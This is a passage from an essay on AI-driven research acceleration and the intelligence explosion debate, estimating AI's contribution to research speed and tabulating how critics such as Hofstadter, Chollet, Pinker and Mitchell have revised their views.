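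If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2, so AI made progress about 1.7 times as fast. That is a large effect, but Anthropic's staff still decided what to work on. Good's argument does not require a self, since each machine designs a successor. Salvaggio's question still matters, because while people remain part of the process, they help determine how fast it can go, and a company hoping for a valuation of $1.4 trillion has a motive to play down people's share of the work.

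### Original claims and latest positions

| Critic | Original claim | Latest position | Date | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hofstadter | Machines that rival human thought are very far off | AI may soon overtake people | 2023 | Dropped, on both timing and concept |
| Brooks | Observers mistake performance for competence | Language models need boxing in, though coding assistants have made real progress | 2026 | Kept |
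| Chollet | General intelligence does not exist, and self-improvement will not explode | General intelligence means adapting to novelty, and its efficiency has a limit | 2026 | First part narrowed, second kept, AGI expected sooner |
| Pinker | Intelligence is not a limitless power to solve problems | AGI is a confused idea, but language models do more than he expected | 2023 | Concept kept, view of abilities changed |
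| Mitchell | Human intelligence cannot be separated from body, emotion and common sense | AI is powerful but jagged, and resembles a cultural technology | 2026 | Kept, with more credit for what AI can do |
| Kelly | Intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless | Intelligence is a compound of many elements | 2025 | Kept |
| Walsh | Superhuman machines will come, but improvements will diminish | AI imitates human intelligence but works differently | 2023 | Kept |
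| Cegłowski | Nobody knows whether intelligence can be maximised | The 2016 talk is still his main statement | 2016 | No revision to assess |
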